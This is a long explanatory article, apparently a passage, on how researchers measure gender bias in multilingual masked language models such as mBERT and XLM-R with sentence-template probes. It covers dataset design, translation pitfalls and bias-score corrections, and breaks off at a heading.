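# Measuring gender bias in multilingual masked language models with sentence templates

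## Masked language models and what a gender probe asks of them

A masked language model learns to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. It trains on very large amounts of human writing, and along with grammar and facts it picks up associations, such as linking some jobs to women and others to men. To test for this link with a simple template probe, a researcher gives the model a sentence such as "[MASK] is a nurse" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "she" and "he" in the gap. Researchers first built these probes for English and have since adapted them to many other languages, where they mostly test mBERT and XLM-R, two models that each cover about a hundred languages.

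### Predicting the hidden word

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the training procedure that later masked models largely follow. A program first splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. BERT's English vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

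The program then picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with the placeholder [MASK], replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the sentence usually becomes "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes becomes "my dog is apple", and sometimes stays the same. The model has to predict the original token in all three cases. The random and unchanged tokens are included because people later use the model on ordinary text, which has no placeholders.

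Inside the model each token starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base size. Twelve layers then revise every vector in the light of all the others. From the final vector at the gap, the model computes a score $z_w$ for each token $w$ in its vocabulary $V$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \text{sentence}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

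Every token gets a nonzero probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that was originally in the gap. BERT's training took a million steps, on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia.

GPT-type generative models work from left to right, predicting each word using only the words before it. In "[MASK] is a nurse", nothing comes before the gap, so such a model would have no context for its prediction. A masked model can use the job title to the right of the gap.

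### One sentence in two languages

The English sentence reaches the model as four tokens, with a marker at each end. The model returns 30,000 probabilities for the gap, one for each token in its vocabulary. In an invented example, "she" gets 0.50 and "he" gets 0.10. The other 0.40 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including "mother", "who", first names, and thousands of tokens that make no sense there. The researcher uses only the probabilities for "she" and "he". The model gets no further training, and the sentence contains no question about gender.

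*Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2022) used the frame "[pronoun] er [occupation]" for Norwegian. For a nurse, the probe is "[MASK] er sykepleier", and the two entries to read off are "hun" (she) and "han" (he). The procedure is the same, but Norwegian puts no article before the occupation. It also has a gender-neutral pronoun, "hen", which Touileb and colleagues left out because Norwegians seldom use it and the official job statistics count only women and men. A multilingual model uses one vocabulary for all its languages. The string "han" is also the Swedish and Danish word for "he" and a form of the Spanish verb "to have", and the model has only the rest of the sentence to distinguish them.

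Each [MASK] stands for one token, so a name or job title that the tokenizer splits into several tokens cannot fill a single mask. In most languages, pronouns are short and common enough to be single tokens, which is one reason probes so often mask the pronoun and leave the job title visible.

A model may favour "he" at the start of almost any sentence, whatever the job, so the two probabilities alone do not measure bias. Researchers correct for this with measures such as the log probability bias score.

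### mBERT and XLM-R

mBERT, or Multilingual BERT, is BERT trained on many languages at once. According to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, the model's page on a large site for sharing AI models, its training text comes from the 104 largest Wikipedias. Nobody gave it translations or dictionaries. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, nonetheless found that it carries skills across languages: after extra training on a task in one language, it can often do the task in another, even one with a different script. This worked best between languages of similar structure, and for some pairs it worked systematically worse. An association that a probe finds in a small language could therefore come partly from text in a bigger one.

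XLM-R followed in 2019. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, replaced Wikipedia with 2.5 terabytes of filtered web pages from CommonCrawl, a public archive of the web. They give these dimensions for the two models:

| | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Wikipedia | Web pages | Web pages |
| Languages | 104 | 100 | 100 |
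| Vocabulary (tokens) | 110,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Parameters | 172 million | 270 million | 550 million |

mBERT and XLM-R base differ in size almost entirely because of their vocabularies. Each has twelve layers of the same dimensions, with about 85 million parameters in total, roughly as many as the layers of English-only BERT. The remaining parameters are in the table that stores one vector per token. Neither model reserves layers for particular languages, so all hundred languages share those 85 million parameters.

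Sharing a model among too many languages lowers its accuracy, an effect Conneau and colleagues call the curse of multilinguality. They trained models of the same size on more and more languages and tested them on XNLI, a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially for languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for every language, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100, though the loss is smaller in larger models.

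The languages also share a vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary splits fewer words into pieces. Conneau and colleagues gained 2.8 points on XNLI by enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens while holding the total number of parameters constant. In *EuroBERT*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) saw a related effect when they compared their multilingual model with XLM-R at recognising names in text. The model that split a name into fewer tokens tended to do better on it.

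### Why some languages get so little text

Both models learned from whatever text was available, and the amount available in a language depends far more on who writes online than on how many people speak it. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, measured the Wikipedia files used to train mBERT. English had 15.5 gigabytes, about 1,500 times as much as Yoruba, a major language of West Africa, which had 10 megabytes. Hindi had under 0.2 gigabytes, a small fraction of the amount for Cebuano, a regional language of the Philippines. The web text used to train XLM-R narrows these gaps but still includes 300.8 GiB of English, 49.0 of Norwegian, 1.6 of Swahili and about 0.1 of Breton. Breton falls short of the few hundred megabytes that Conneau and colleagues found a BERT model usually needs, at minimum, to learn a language.

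The developers of both models compensated by sampling languages with little text more often than their share of it would imply. In XLM-R, the chance of drawing a language is proportional to its share of the sentences raised to the power 0.3. English has about 190 times as much text as Swahili, so if sentence counts follow the same ratio, English is drawn only about five times as often in training. However, the extra sampling only repeats the same Swahili text and gives the model nothing new to learn from.

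Wu and Dredze found that mBERT still performed poorly on its smallest languages despite such reweighting. On name recognition, it did much worse than an older, simpler system for the bottom 30% of its languages, and fell more than ten points behind for the very smallest. To test whether sharing one model across languages was the cause, they trained separate BERT models for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba. Those models did even worse than mBERT, so the shortage of text looks like the main cause. Results from XLM-R large, which was trained on the web collection, support this. It reached 73.9% accuracy on XNLI in Swahili, compared with 50.4% for mBERT, although some of that gain comes from its larger size.

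This makes the results of a gender probe ambiguous. A model that has learned little about the word for "nurse" in some language may appear fair because it gives the female and the male word similar probabilities, when it has simply learned no association between the job and either gender.

### Masked models in 2026

Masked models are a type of encoder, a model that turns text into vectors for other programs to use. They do not write fluent text, and the large generative models behind today's chatbots have long had more public attention, but they are still heavily used for narrower work. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) points to their low running cost and to three jobs they do for generative models: finding the documents that a chatbot draws on for its answer, filtering training text for quality, and scoring outputs during reinforcement learning. *Seq vs Seq* gives another reason to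 use encoders. It trained encoders and generative models with matching designs on the same data, and according to the summary in *NeoMME* (2026), the encoders were stronger at classification and retrieval and the generative models at generation.

*mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) still described XLM-R as the state of the art among massively multilingual encoders, six years after its release, and said that people generally no longer use mBERT. The claim about mBERT seems too strong, since Hugging Face lists 3.51 million downloads for it, against 6.96 million for XLM-R large. Automated systems account for an unknown part of both figures, but mBERT is clearly still in use.

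Newer models have started to replace them. Marone and colleagues trained mmBERT on 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, most of them added only in the last phase of training. Its base version averages 72.8 on XTREME, a collection of multilingual tasks, compared with 70.4 for XLM-R base, though XLM-R base is still better at recognising names. EuroBERT covers only 15 languages but comes in sizes up to 2.1 billion parameters. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) offers a small family of models for 35 languages. Like BERT, mmBERT and EuroBERT were trained to fill in masked tokens, so a probe written for XLM-R should run on them with little change.

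### Gender bias and two kinds of harm

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) defines gender bias as systematic negative treatment of people based on their gender. Gender here means the social category, but linguists originally used the word for classes of nouns, such as masculine and feminine. In many languages, both senses matter for a probe, because the form of a job title can depend on the gender of the person who holds the job.

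Definitions of bias for models are more technical. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, describe it as inequalities in a model's output or performance when it handles text about different social groups. Touileb and colleagues also draw on a definition of bias as the distance between a model's predictions and ideal ones. This definition has the advantage of requiring researchers to state the ideal. For Norwegian nurses, it could be equal probabilities for "hun" and "han", or probabilities that match the real share of women in the profession, the standard Touileb and colleagues chose. Whichever definition a study adopts, its probe measures only whether gendered words become more or less probable next to a given job or trait.

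A biased model can lead to two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from how a model portrays people, for example when it produces stereotypes or describes one group less favourably than another. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities such as jobs, loans or services. Touileb and colleagues use nurses to show the difference. Most nurses in Norway are women, and a model that reflects this may not be a problem in itself, but an employer's system that used the same pattern to reject male applicants would do serious harm.

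A template probe bears directly only on representational harm, because it involves no applicant and no decision. Gamboa and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models and report that the studies analyse only representational harm. They attribute this to a lack of labelled data, which leaves most languages other than English with few systems that allocate anything. That may be right for Hausa or Javanese, but it's less convincing for Chinese, Spanish, French and German, the languages that researchers in their survey tested most often. The ease of running a probe has probably played a part as well.

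### Why researchers read the predictions directly

Before masked models, researchers looked for bias in word vectors. Systems such as GloVe store one fixed vector per word, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses this similarity to measure whether male names lie closer to career words and female names closer to family words. On GloVe, the test finds a strong effect in that direction.

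BERT computes a new vector for a word in every sentence. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) report that May and colleagues had earlier applied WEAT to such models and found no clear sign of bias, with significance levels that varied widely between gender tests. Kurita and colleagues then ran WEAT on BERT, placing the words in short template sentences and taking the vectors from the last layer. None of the five associations they tested, three of them about gender, was statistically significant. All five were significant when they instead used the model's predicted probabilities for sentences like "[MASK] is a programmer". For the association of men with careers and women with families, this method gave an effect size of 1.13, compared with 0.50 for WEAT on BERT and 1.81 for GloVe.

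The comparison is not entirely even, because Kurita and colleagues replaced many of the original test words with common ones such as "he" and "she" for their own method. The original words often made the sentences ungrammatical. Some of the extra sensitivity may come from this change. They also acknowledge that the vector test might work on BERT if someone found a better way to extract the vectors. Still, masked training teaches a model to predict hidden tokens, and a researcher who uses those predictions does not have to decide which layer to take vectors from or how to compare them.

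## Choosing the people, the attributes and the sentence frames

Before reading any probabilities, a researcher has to write the sentences. Each one combines a person word, an attribute and a frame, and all three affect what the score measures. The Bias Evaluation Corpus with Professions, or BEC-Pro, makes a good running example because its creators explained most of their choices. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, built it to test one English and one German BERT model. It has five frames:

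| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [person] is a [occupation]. | [person] ist [occupation]. |
| 2 | [person] works as a [occupation]. | [person] arbeitet als [occupation]. |
| 3 | [person] applied for the position of [occupation]. | [person] hat sich auf die Stelle als [occupation] beworben. |
| 4 | [person], the [occupation], had a good day at work. | [person], die/der [occupation], hatte einen guten Arbeitstag. |
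| 5 | [person] wants to become a [occupation]. | [person] will [occupation] werden. |

Eighteen person words, such as "he", "this woman" and "my brother", go in the first slot. Sixty occupations go in the second: 20 that mostly women do in the United States, 20 that mostly men do, and 20 with an even split. Combining these with five sentence frames gives 5 × 18 × 60 = 5,400 sentences per language.

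Each sentence then gets three masked versions:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | My son is a medical records technician. |
| Person word masked | My [MASK] is a medical records technician. |
| Occupation masked | My son is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]. |
| Both masked | My [MASK] is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]. |

The word "my" is never masked, and a job title gets one mask per token. To score the sentence, Bartl and colleagues compare the probability of "son" when the job title is visible with its probability when both "son" and the job title are masked.

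### Person words

BEC-Pro's person words come from an older test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced that corpus to check whether programs that rate the emotion in a text give different ratings when the gender or race of the person mentioned changes. Bartl and colleagues kept nine of its ten pairs of gendered words and phrases. They dropped "this girl" and "this boy" because children seldom appear in sentences about work. The pair would also have been uneven, since people use "girl" for grown women more than "boy" for grown men.

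Pronouns are the simplest choice because they are short, common and convey little about a person beyond gender, but results depend on which pronouns a researcher picks. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) tested 60 occupations in 51 frames for "he" and "she" and another 51 for "his" and "her". Their score is the average gap between the probabilities of the male and female words on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so zero means equal probabilities. English BERT base scored 1.27 for "he" and "she", meaning the likelier pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as probable as the other. It scored 2.51 for "his" and "her", or nearly six times. The choice of pronouns also changed how models ranked. RoBERTa base, another English model, looked more biased than BERT base on "he" and "she" (1.64) but less biased on "his" and "her"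 (1.58). Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the frames had to change with the pronouns, from "[MASK] dreams of being" to "[MASK] dream is to become".

Nouns for relatives convey more than gender. A son is younger than his father, "mom" and "dad" are informal, and "my husband" also gives information about the speaker. If a model links "my daughter" to nursing, it may have learned how parents write about their children's careers rather than how people write about women in general. Averaging over many person words reduces these effects, but seven of BEC-Pro's nine pairs are relatives or partners, so its averages mostly describe family members.

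Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, found a similar problem in StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences written by crowdworkers. They reviewed 250 of its gender items and removed 103 as not really about gender. Many of those removed used words such as "grandma" or "schoolboy" in sentences where the stereotype concerned age.

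Templates can also use first names, most of which suggest a gender, but names also suggest age, ethnicity and class. Hossain and colleagues took 29 male and 29 female names from a century of US records, so their list includes Betty and Dorothy as well as Ashley and Amanda, names whose bearers are on average decades younger. Names also differ in frequency, and a model may give "John" a higher probability than "Shaniqua" simply because "John" appears more often in its training data.

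Tokenization makes this worse, because the names that fit a single mask are not a representative sample. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, checked 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that BERT's vocabulary includes White names and male names as single tokens much more often than others. Kurita and colleagues had earlier tried to test associations with African American names, but only five of the names on their list were in BERT's vocabulary. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, found a similar gender gap in 12 newer tokenizers from generative models. Among common names, 49.8% of male ones were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of female ones. After adjusting for frequency and length, they found that a male name still had 3.4 times the odds of a female name of being a single token.

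Leaving the name visible and masking something else avoids the single-token limit, but the number of tokens can still affect the result. An and Rudinger put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where the right answer should not depend on the name, and recorded which wrong answers misled a BERT model for each name. The errors differed by gender, ethnicity and number of tokens, in nearly every case even when they held the other two constant. A gap between a male and a female name can therefore have several causes, and isolating gender requires matching the names on all the others. BEC-Pro uses no names, although forty were available in the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

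Researchers often reuse such word lists in new settings without re-examining them. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, traced the lists used in earlier bias studies and found that this was common and that researchers had little guidance on how to choose a list. BEC-Pro is a mild case. Its person words were first used in a test of emotion ratings, then reused in a test of occupations, and later translated into German.

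### Occupations and other attributes

Bartl and colleagues chose occupations by a rule, partly to keep their own assumptions out of the list. They took 2019 US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for detailed occupations with more than 50,000 workers and selected the 20 with the highest share of women (88.3% to 98.7%), the 20 with the lowest (0.7% to 3.3%) and 20 close to parity (48.5% to 53.3%). Researchers can use these shares to check whether the model's associations follow the labour market or exaggerate its gender imbalances.

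However, the rule excludes familiar jobs such as doctor, lawyer and software developer, because no occupation in BEC-Pro has a female share between 3.3% and 48.5% or between 53.3% and 88.3%. The extreme groups also differ in more than gender. Nearly all the male-dominated jobs are manual trades such as roofer, plumber and bus mechanic, while the female-dominated ones are mostly in health care, childcare and offices. A model that had learned only to associate men with construction sites would therefore do well on this list.

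Official job titles are too long for a simple sentence, so Bartl and colleagues shortened them, for example from "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" to "bookkeeper". The shorter titles were also more likely to be in BERT's vocabulary. However, shortening made some titles ambiguous. The worst case was "taper", from "drywall installers, ceiling tile installers, and tapers". A taper seals the joints between sheets of plasterboard, but the word usually means to narrow towards a point. Its results differed from those of the other male-dominated jobs, which Bartl and colleagues attribute to this ambiguity. "Conductor", short for "railroad conductors and yardmasters", has a similar problem, since the word often refers to orchestra conductors in BERT's training text.

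A list based on US statistics may also fit other countries badly. Many people in the United States work as paralegals, dental hygienists and billing clerks, but some countries have few of them or divide the work differently. Each country's own statistics give a better local test but make comparison harder. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (2023) used separate lists for different countries and concluded that the differences between them make models difficult to rank across languages.

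Kurita and colleagues tested BERT on job titles, skills, and 234 positive and 292 negative character traits. BERT associated 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative ones more strongly with "he" than with "she". The similar figures point to a general lean towards "he" in that sentence, whatever the trait. If the test had used only positive traits, the result would have looked like a favourable view of men.

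### The frame

Most researchers keep frames short and plain, so that the person word and the attribute are the only meaningful words. Kiritchenko and Mohammad chose eleven frames after several rounds of discussion and deliberately left emotion out of some, such as "[person] has two children". After filling the slots, they also had to correct the grammar, changing "she" to "her" when the person was the object of the verb.

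Very short frames can produce ungrammatical sentences. For their tests on occupations and traits, Kurita and colleagues used "[person] is [attribute]", which works for "she is honest" but not for "she is programmer", which lacks an article. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a toolkit for European languages, began with even shorter frames that contain only the person word followed by the attribute. These frames have no other words to translate, which helps when a project covers many languages. But masked models learn from real text, where "he programmer" almost never occurs, so their probabilities for such a string may have little to do with how they handle normal sentences.

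Longer frames sound more natural but bring in extra meaning. In BEC-Pro, the person already has the job in frames 1, 2 and 4, has applied for it in frame 3 and only hopes for it in frame 5. A model could reasonably respond differently to these, because more women may want to enter a trade than already work in it. Hossain and colleagues used 153 frames, but many are variations on one theme, such as dreaming of being, being determined to be or being passionate about becoming something. Averaging over them reduces the influence of any single phrase but adds few new situations. Bartl and colleagues acknowledge that a frame's wording influences the result and suggest drawing sentences at random from real text instead. Later studies found that even small changes to the wording can affect the result.

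### Which slot to mask

Masking the person word measures which gender the model rates as more probable in a given job. Hossain and colleagues did this by comparing "he" with "she" in "[MASK] dreams of being a good engineer". They also masked the job to measure which jobs the model rates as more probable for a given gender, comparing "engineer" with "nurse" in "he dreams of being a good [MASK]".

In theory the two directions can give the same answer. Let $P(\text{she})$ be the probability of "she" when the job is masked too, and $P(\text{nurse})$ the probability of "nurse" when the person word is masked too. If all the model's predictions came from one consistent set of sentence probabilities, Bayes' rule would give:

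$$\frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{nurse})}{P(\text{she})} = \frac{P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{she})}{P(\text{nurse})}$$

If a masked model's predictions were consistent with each other, seeing "nurse" would raise the probability of "she" by the same factor as seeing "she" raises the probability of "nurse". But the model predicts each gap separately, and its training doesn't force the predictions to agree, so the two factors can differ. Predicting the pronoun and predicting the occupation also have different practical problems.

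If the researcher masks the person word, the score needs a correction for the model's general lean towards one gender, which is why BEC-Pro also masks both slots. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), a set of 1,508 crowdsourced sentence pairs about stereotypes, avoids this problem by leaving the words that identify the group unmasked. It masks the words that both sentences share, one at a time, and checks which group makes those words more probable.

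If the researcher masks the attribute, the model tends to favour common words. It may prefer "lazy" to "diligent" for any group of people because "lazy" is more frequent. StereoSet doesn't control for this, because it counts how often a model prefers the stereotypical word for one group, such as women, without testing the same sentence with men. Pikuliak and colleagues made that comparison by swapping the genders. The preferences for women and men were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.95 in English and 0.97 in their own Slovak set. Of the English gender items that had counted as evidence of stereotyping, 39% showed an even stronger preference for the "stereotypical" word after the swap. The original groups got slightly higher scores overall, so some bias may be present, but the raw preference for a word is very weak evidence of it. A probe that masks the job should therefore compare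 the same job across genders, such as "nurse" after "she" and after "he", rather than compare different jobs.

A job title also has to be a single token to fill the mask. Hossain and colleagues found that several of their job titles were not single tokens in the vocabularies of RoBERTa and ALBERT, another English model, so they could not run this version on either.

Some researchers let the model choose the word freely and study what it produces. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) gave a Maltese model male and female versions of the frame "[X] jaħdem bħala [MASK]" ("[X] works as a [MASK]") and got clearly different occupations. *UnMASKed* (2024) masked verbs, adverbs and adjectives as well as pronouns to find out which actions and qualities a model supplies for women and men at work. Stańczak describes a related design that generates words directly next to politicians' names.

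This approach is harder for a model, and multilingual models can fail at it. In *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models*, Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein (2023) had mBERT and XLM-R complete sentences in Czech, Slovak and Polish. For the Slovak version of "the woman is", mBERT's top three completions were the fragments "dr", "sv" and "sp". XLM-R produced more real words, but many of its sentences were still nonsensical or ungrammatical. The researchers judged both models unsuitable for the task and measured bias only in monolingual ones. If they had masked the person word and read the probabilities of "he" and "she", they would have got a score from mBERT for every sentence, with no sign that anything was wrong. Reading a model's free completions is a quick check to run before trusting such a score.

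### Translating a template

Many probes for other languages are adapted from English ones. Gamboa and colleagues found that 33% of the 106 papers in their survey adapted an existing test, 42% built a new one, and 25% did both. Authors did a significant part of the work on about half of the 124 tests in these papers. Paid annotators or experts contributed to 27% of the tests and crowdworkers to 17%, while 24% relied on software for tasks such as translating sentences or filling slots.

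For the German half of BEC-Pro, Bartl and colleagues looked up each shortened job title in the online dictionary dict.cc, in a masculine and a feminine form, and a native speaker corrected the results. This resolved the ambiguity of "taper", because the German "Trockenbaumonteur" can only mean someone who installs drywall. Other titles changed meaning, apparently because the translation started from the short form and not from the official category. "Medical records technician" became "Medizintechniker", which normally means someone who looks after medical equipment. "Phlebotomist", a person who draws blood, became "Phlebologe", a doctor who treats veins. "Operating engineer", a driver of construction machinery, became "Betriebsingenieur", an engineer who runs a plant. These titles are correct German, so a fluency check would not catch the errors, but the US workforce shares attached to them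 belong to different jobs. The masculine and feminine forms caused a bigger problem, because German grammar largely determined the scores.

Machine translation is faster and allows larger template sets. Martinková and colleagues used Google Translate for 750 Scandinavian templates, had a native speaker of the three target languages check them, and wrote another 173 by hand about stereotypes common in the region. The monolingual models produced more hurtful words for the translated templates than for the handwritten ones, but the two sets cover different topics, so translation may not have caused the difference.

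Automatic translation also affected how they measured the results. They counted hurtful words with HurtLex, a word list that software translated into over 100 languages. A native speaker recognised only 2,231 (74%) of its 3,015 Czech entries as Czech words.

A well-translated sentence can still make little sense in another culture. Gamboa and colleagues cite a Korean research team that replaced rugby with basketball because few Koreans follow rugby. Translators have to drop English stereotypes that have no counterpart in the new culture, and a translated test cannot contain stereotypes that its English authors never thought of. One project in rural India avoided this second problem by holding workshops where local women supplied Hindi sentences about gender, which linked men with curiosity and women with reserve. Most teams leave no record of such decisions. For 52% of the tests, Gamboa and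 colleagues could tell that people from the culture had taken part but not which problems they had dealt with, and for another 11% they found no attention to culture.

### Non-binary people

BEC-Pro treats gender as binary, and Bartl and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out non-binary people can itself cause representational harm. Gamboa and colleagues found that 68% of the 106 papers also used only a male-female binary. Another 17% included non-binary identities, and 8% included transgender people.

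Some of the obstacles to adding a third pronoun are linguistic. In English, "they" is the obvious choice, but it does not fit "[MASK] is a nurse" because it takes a plural verb. "[MASK] are a nurse" rules out "he" and "she" instead. A frame such as "[MASK] applied for the position of nurse" accepts all three pronouns, but "they" can still refer to several people, so its probability partly reflects the plural use.

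Martinková and colleagues used descriptions in place of pronouns. Their Czech templates include "ten muž je" (the man is), "ta žena je" (the woman is), "ten člověk je" (the person is) and "ta nebinární osoba je" (the non-binary person is). In Slovak and Polish, the models produced the fewest hurtful words for non-binary subjects. Martinková and colleagues suspect that the models responded mainly to the word "person" and that "non-binary" had little effect. The Czech model produced the most hurtful words for non-binary subjects, at least in its top five completions. If the models have rarely seen the phrase, neither result is strong evidence about attitudes towards non-binary people. The Czech nouns for "person" also have grammatical gender. "Osoba" is feminine and takes "ta", like "woman", while "člověk" is masculine and takes "ten", like "man", so neither template is grammatically neutral.

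## Turning predicted probabilities into a bias score

A masked model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a gender probe has to reduce these to one number per sentence. The simplest such number is the female share, the probability of "she" divided by the combined probability of "she" and "he":

$$\text{female share} = \frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{she}) + P(\text{he})}$$

A share of 0.5 means that the model gives both pronouns the same probability. The other tokens don't affect the share, because softmax divides every token's value by the same total, which cancels out of the fraction. But the share doesn't show how probable the two pronouns were overall. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 give a share of 0.83, and so do 0.0005 and 0.0001, although in the second case the model gives almost no probability to either pronoun. Reporting the combined probability next to the share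 would let readers tell these cases apart.

A bigger problem is the model's general preference for one gender. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.615 in "[MASK] is a doctor". But "he" commonly gets a higher probability than "she" even when the sentence names no job, so the share cannot separate a stereotype about doctors from this general preference.

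### Correcting for the general lean

Kurita and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each probability with the one the model gives when it cannot see the attribute. Their method has four steps:

1. Mask the person word and leave the attribute visible, as in "[MASK] is a programmer". Read off the probability of "he", $P(\text{he})$.
2. Mask the attribute too, which gives "[MASK] is a [MASK]". The probability of "he" in the opening gap is now its prior probability, $P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})$.
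3. Divide $P(\text{he})$ by $P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})$ and take the natural logarithm. This is the association score of "he" with "programmer".
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract its association score from that of "he".

The result is the log probability bias score:

$$B = \ln\frac{P(\text{he})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{she})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

With this order of subtraction, a positive score indicates bias toward male terms and a negative score bias toward female terms. The order is a convention and can differ between papers, so readers need to check it before comparing scores.

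Here is an invented example for "[MASK] is a nurse":

| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the job visible | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Prior probability | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability divided by prior | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Association score | −0.41 | 0.69 |

The female share is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third, so the model favours "he" by two to one. The bias score is −0.41 − 0.69 = −1.10, which leans female. Rearranging the formula shows where the difference comes from:

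$$B = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.10} = \ln 2 - \ln 6 = -\ln 3 \approx -1.10$$

Without the job, "he" is six times as likely as "she". With "nurse" in the sentence, "he" is only twice as likely, so the word shifts the odds towards "she" by a factor of three.

Both numbers are valid. The female share describes which pronoun the model would put in the gap, which matters to anyone who uses its predictions directly. The corrected score describes how the job title changes that prediction. Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, use the same example of a nurse and stress that the corrected value measures an association, not how likely a word is to occur. For example, a model that favours "he" by six to one in every sentence would score zero for every occupation, because the job title doesn't change its prediction, but it would still default to "he".

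The two association scores are also worth reading separately. Bartl and colleagues report average scores for the person words in BEC-Pro on English BERT. The differences in this table follow from their figures:

| Occupations | Male person words | Female person words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | −0.68 | 0.50 | −1.18 |
| Even split | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| Mostly men | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.99 |

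A difference of −1.18 means the job titles shifted the odds towards female words by a factor of about 3.3. For male-dominated and evenly split jobs, female words become less likely, while the probability of male words changes little. For jobs held mostly by women, female words become more likely and male words less likely.

A job title can make both "he" and "she" less likely, or both more likely, because the model spreads its probability over thousands of words. The male and female scores can therefore both be negative or both be positive. Bartl and colleagues found negative scores for male words with titles such as "electrical assembler", and suspect the reason is that these titles are rare. Researchers need to compare the two scores before treating a negative male score as evidence that the model leans towards women.

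### When the correction changes the ranking

In the frame "[MASK] is a [occupation]", masking a one-token job always produces the same sentence, "[MASK] is a [MASK]". The priors are then the same for every job, and the correction subtracts a constant $c$:

$$B(\text{job}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{job})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{job})} - c, \qquad c = \ln\frac{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

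Subtracting a constant moves the zero point and leaves the order of the jobs alone. Two more invented jobs, with the same priors as before, illustrate this:

| Job | $P(\text{he})$ | $P(\text{she})$ | Female share | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Plumber | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.30 |

Both measures rank the three jobs in the same order, but the female share shows all three leaning male, while the corrected score shows only the plumber leaning male. A claim such as "most jobs lean male" therefore depends on whether the score corrects for the prior. A rank correlation between the scores and real workforce shares would be the same either way.

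It is not obvious that the zero point is neutral. If a model's predictions were all consistent with each other, the prior for "he" would be a weighted average over every attribute $a$ that could fill the other gap:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he}) = \sum_{a} P(a)\, P(\text{he} \mid a)$$

In "[MASK] is a [MASK]", the second mask can be filled by words such as "man", "city" and "song" as well as by jobs. A score of zero then means that a job is as male as the average completion, rather than the average job. A template such as "[MASK] works as a [MASK]" limits the completions to occupations, which makes a score of zero more meaningful.

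The constant also changes whenever the masked sentence does. "Engineer" needs the article "an", so its prior comes from "[MASK] is an [MASK]". Longer job titles cause more trouble, because a title such as "kindergarten teacher" needs two masks. The extra mask indicates a longer phrase, which can change the probabilities the model assigns to the pronouns. Suppose two masks reduce the prior odds of "he" from 6:1 to 3:1. A two-token job with 2:1 odds for "he" would then score $\ln 2 - \ln 3$, or −0.41, whereas the nurse, with the same 2:1 odds, scores −1.10.

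When job titles differ in their number of tokens, the correction can therefore reorder the jobs for reasons unrelated to gender. The risk is greater in multilingual work, since a title may be one token in English and four in Finnish, and mBERT and XLM-R may split the same title differently. One check is to rescore all the jobs with a single shared prior and see whether the ranking changes.

### Kurita's results for English BERT

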